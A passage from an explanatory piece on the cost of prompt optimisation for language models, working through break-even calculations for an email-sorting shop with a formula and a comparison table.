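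Trained prompters such as BPO also add a model call to every query. The target model can't start until the prompter has finished, so the user waits longer.

The developer also has to retest the prompt when the provider changes the model. Lu and colleagues say that their prompts may need optimising again after such a change. Retesting comes first and is much cheaper than optimising again, because the developer runs only the seed prompt and the optimised one on each example. With 230 examples, that takes 460 calls.

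### When does a search pay for itself?

A search breaks even after

one-off cost / (saving per query − extra running cost per query)

queries. Suppose a wrongly sorted email costs the shop 50 cents of staff time. A five-point gain in accuracy then saves 2.5 cents per email. The search costs $75, in the middle of Mombaerts and colleagues' range, and labelling 500 emails at 25 cents each costs another $125. Input tokens cost $1 per million and output tokens $5. The rewriter in the table costs $600 to train, including labelling, and reads and writes 300 tokens per email.

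| Option | Saving per email | Extra running cost per email | One-off cost | Emails to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 more prompt tokens, five-point gain | 2.5 cents | 0.10 cents | $200 | 8,300 |
| The same prompt, but a true gain of two points | 1.0 cents | 0.10 cents | $200 | 22,200 |
| Rewriter for every email, five-point gain | 2.5 cents | 0.18 cents | $600 | 25,900 |
| 36,000 more prompt tokens, five-point gain | 2.5 cents | 3.60 cents | $200 | never |

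At 2,000 emails a month, the first option pays for itself in just over four months. If the true gain is only two points, breaking even takes 11 months, so a developer who trusts an exaggerated validation score can misjudge whether the search is worthwhile. The longest prompt loses money on every email, regardless of what the search cost.

If the provider changes the model every six months, only the first option is likely to break even before the next change. The next search would drop to $75 because the shop can reuse its labelled emails, and it would break even after about 3,100 emails, which is less than two months' worth. Retesting both prompts on 230 emails would cost under a dollar, assuming short prompts and one-word answers, so the shop could afford to do it every week.
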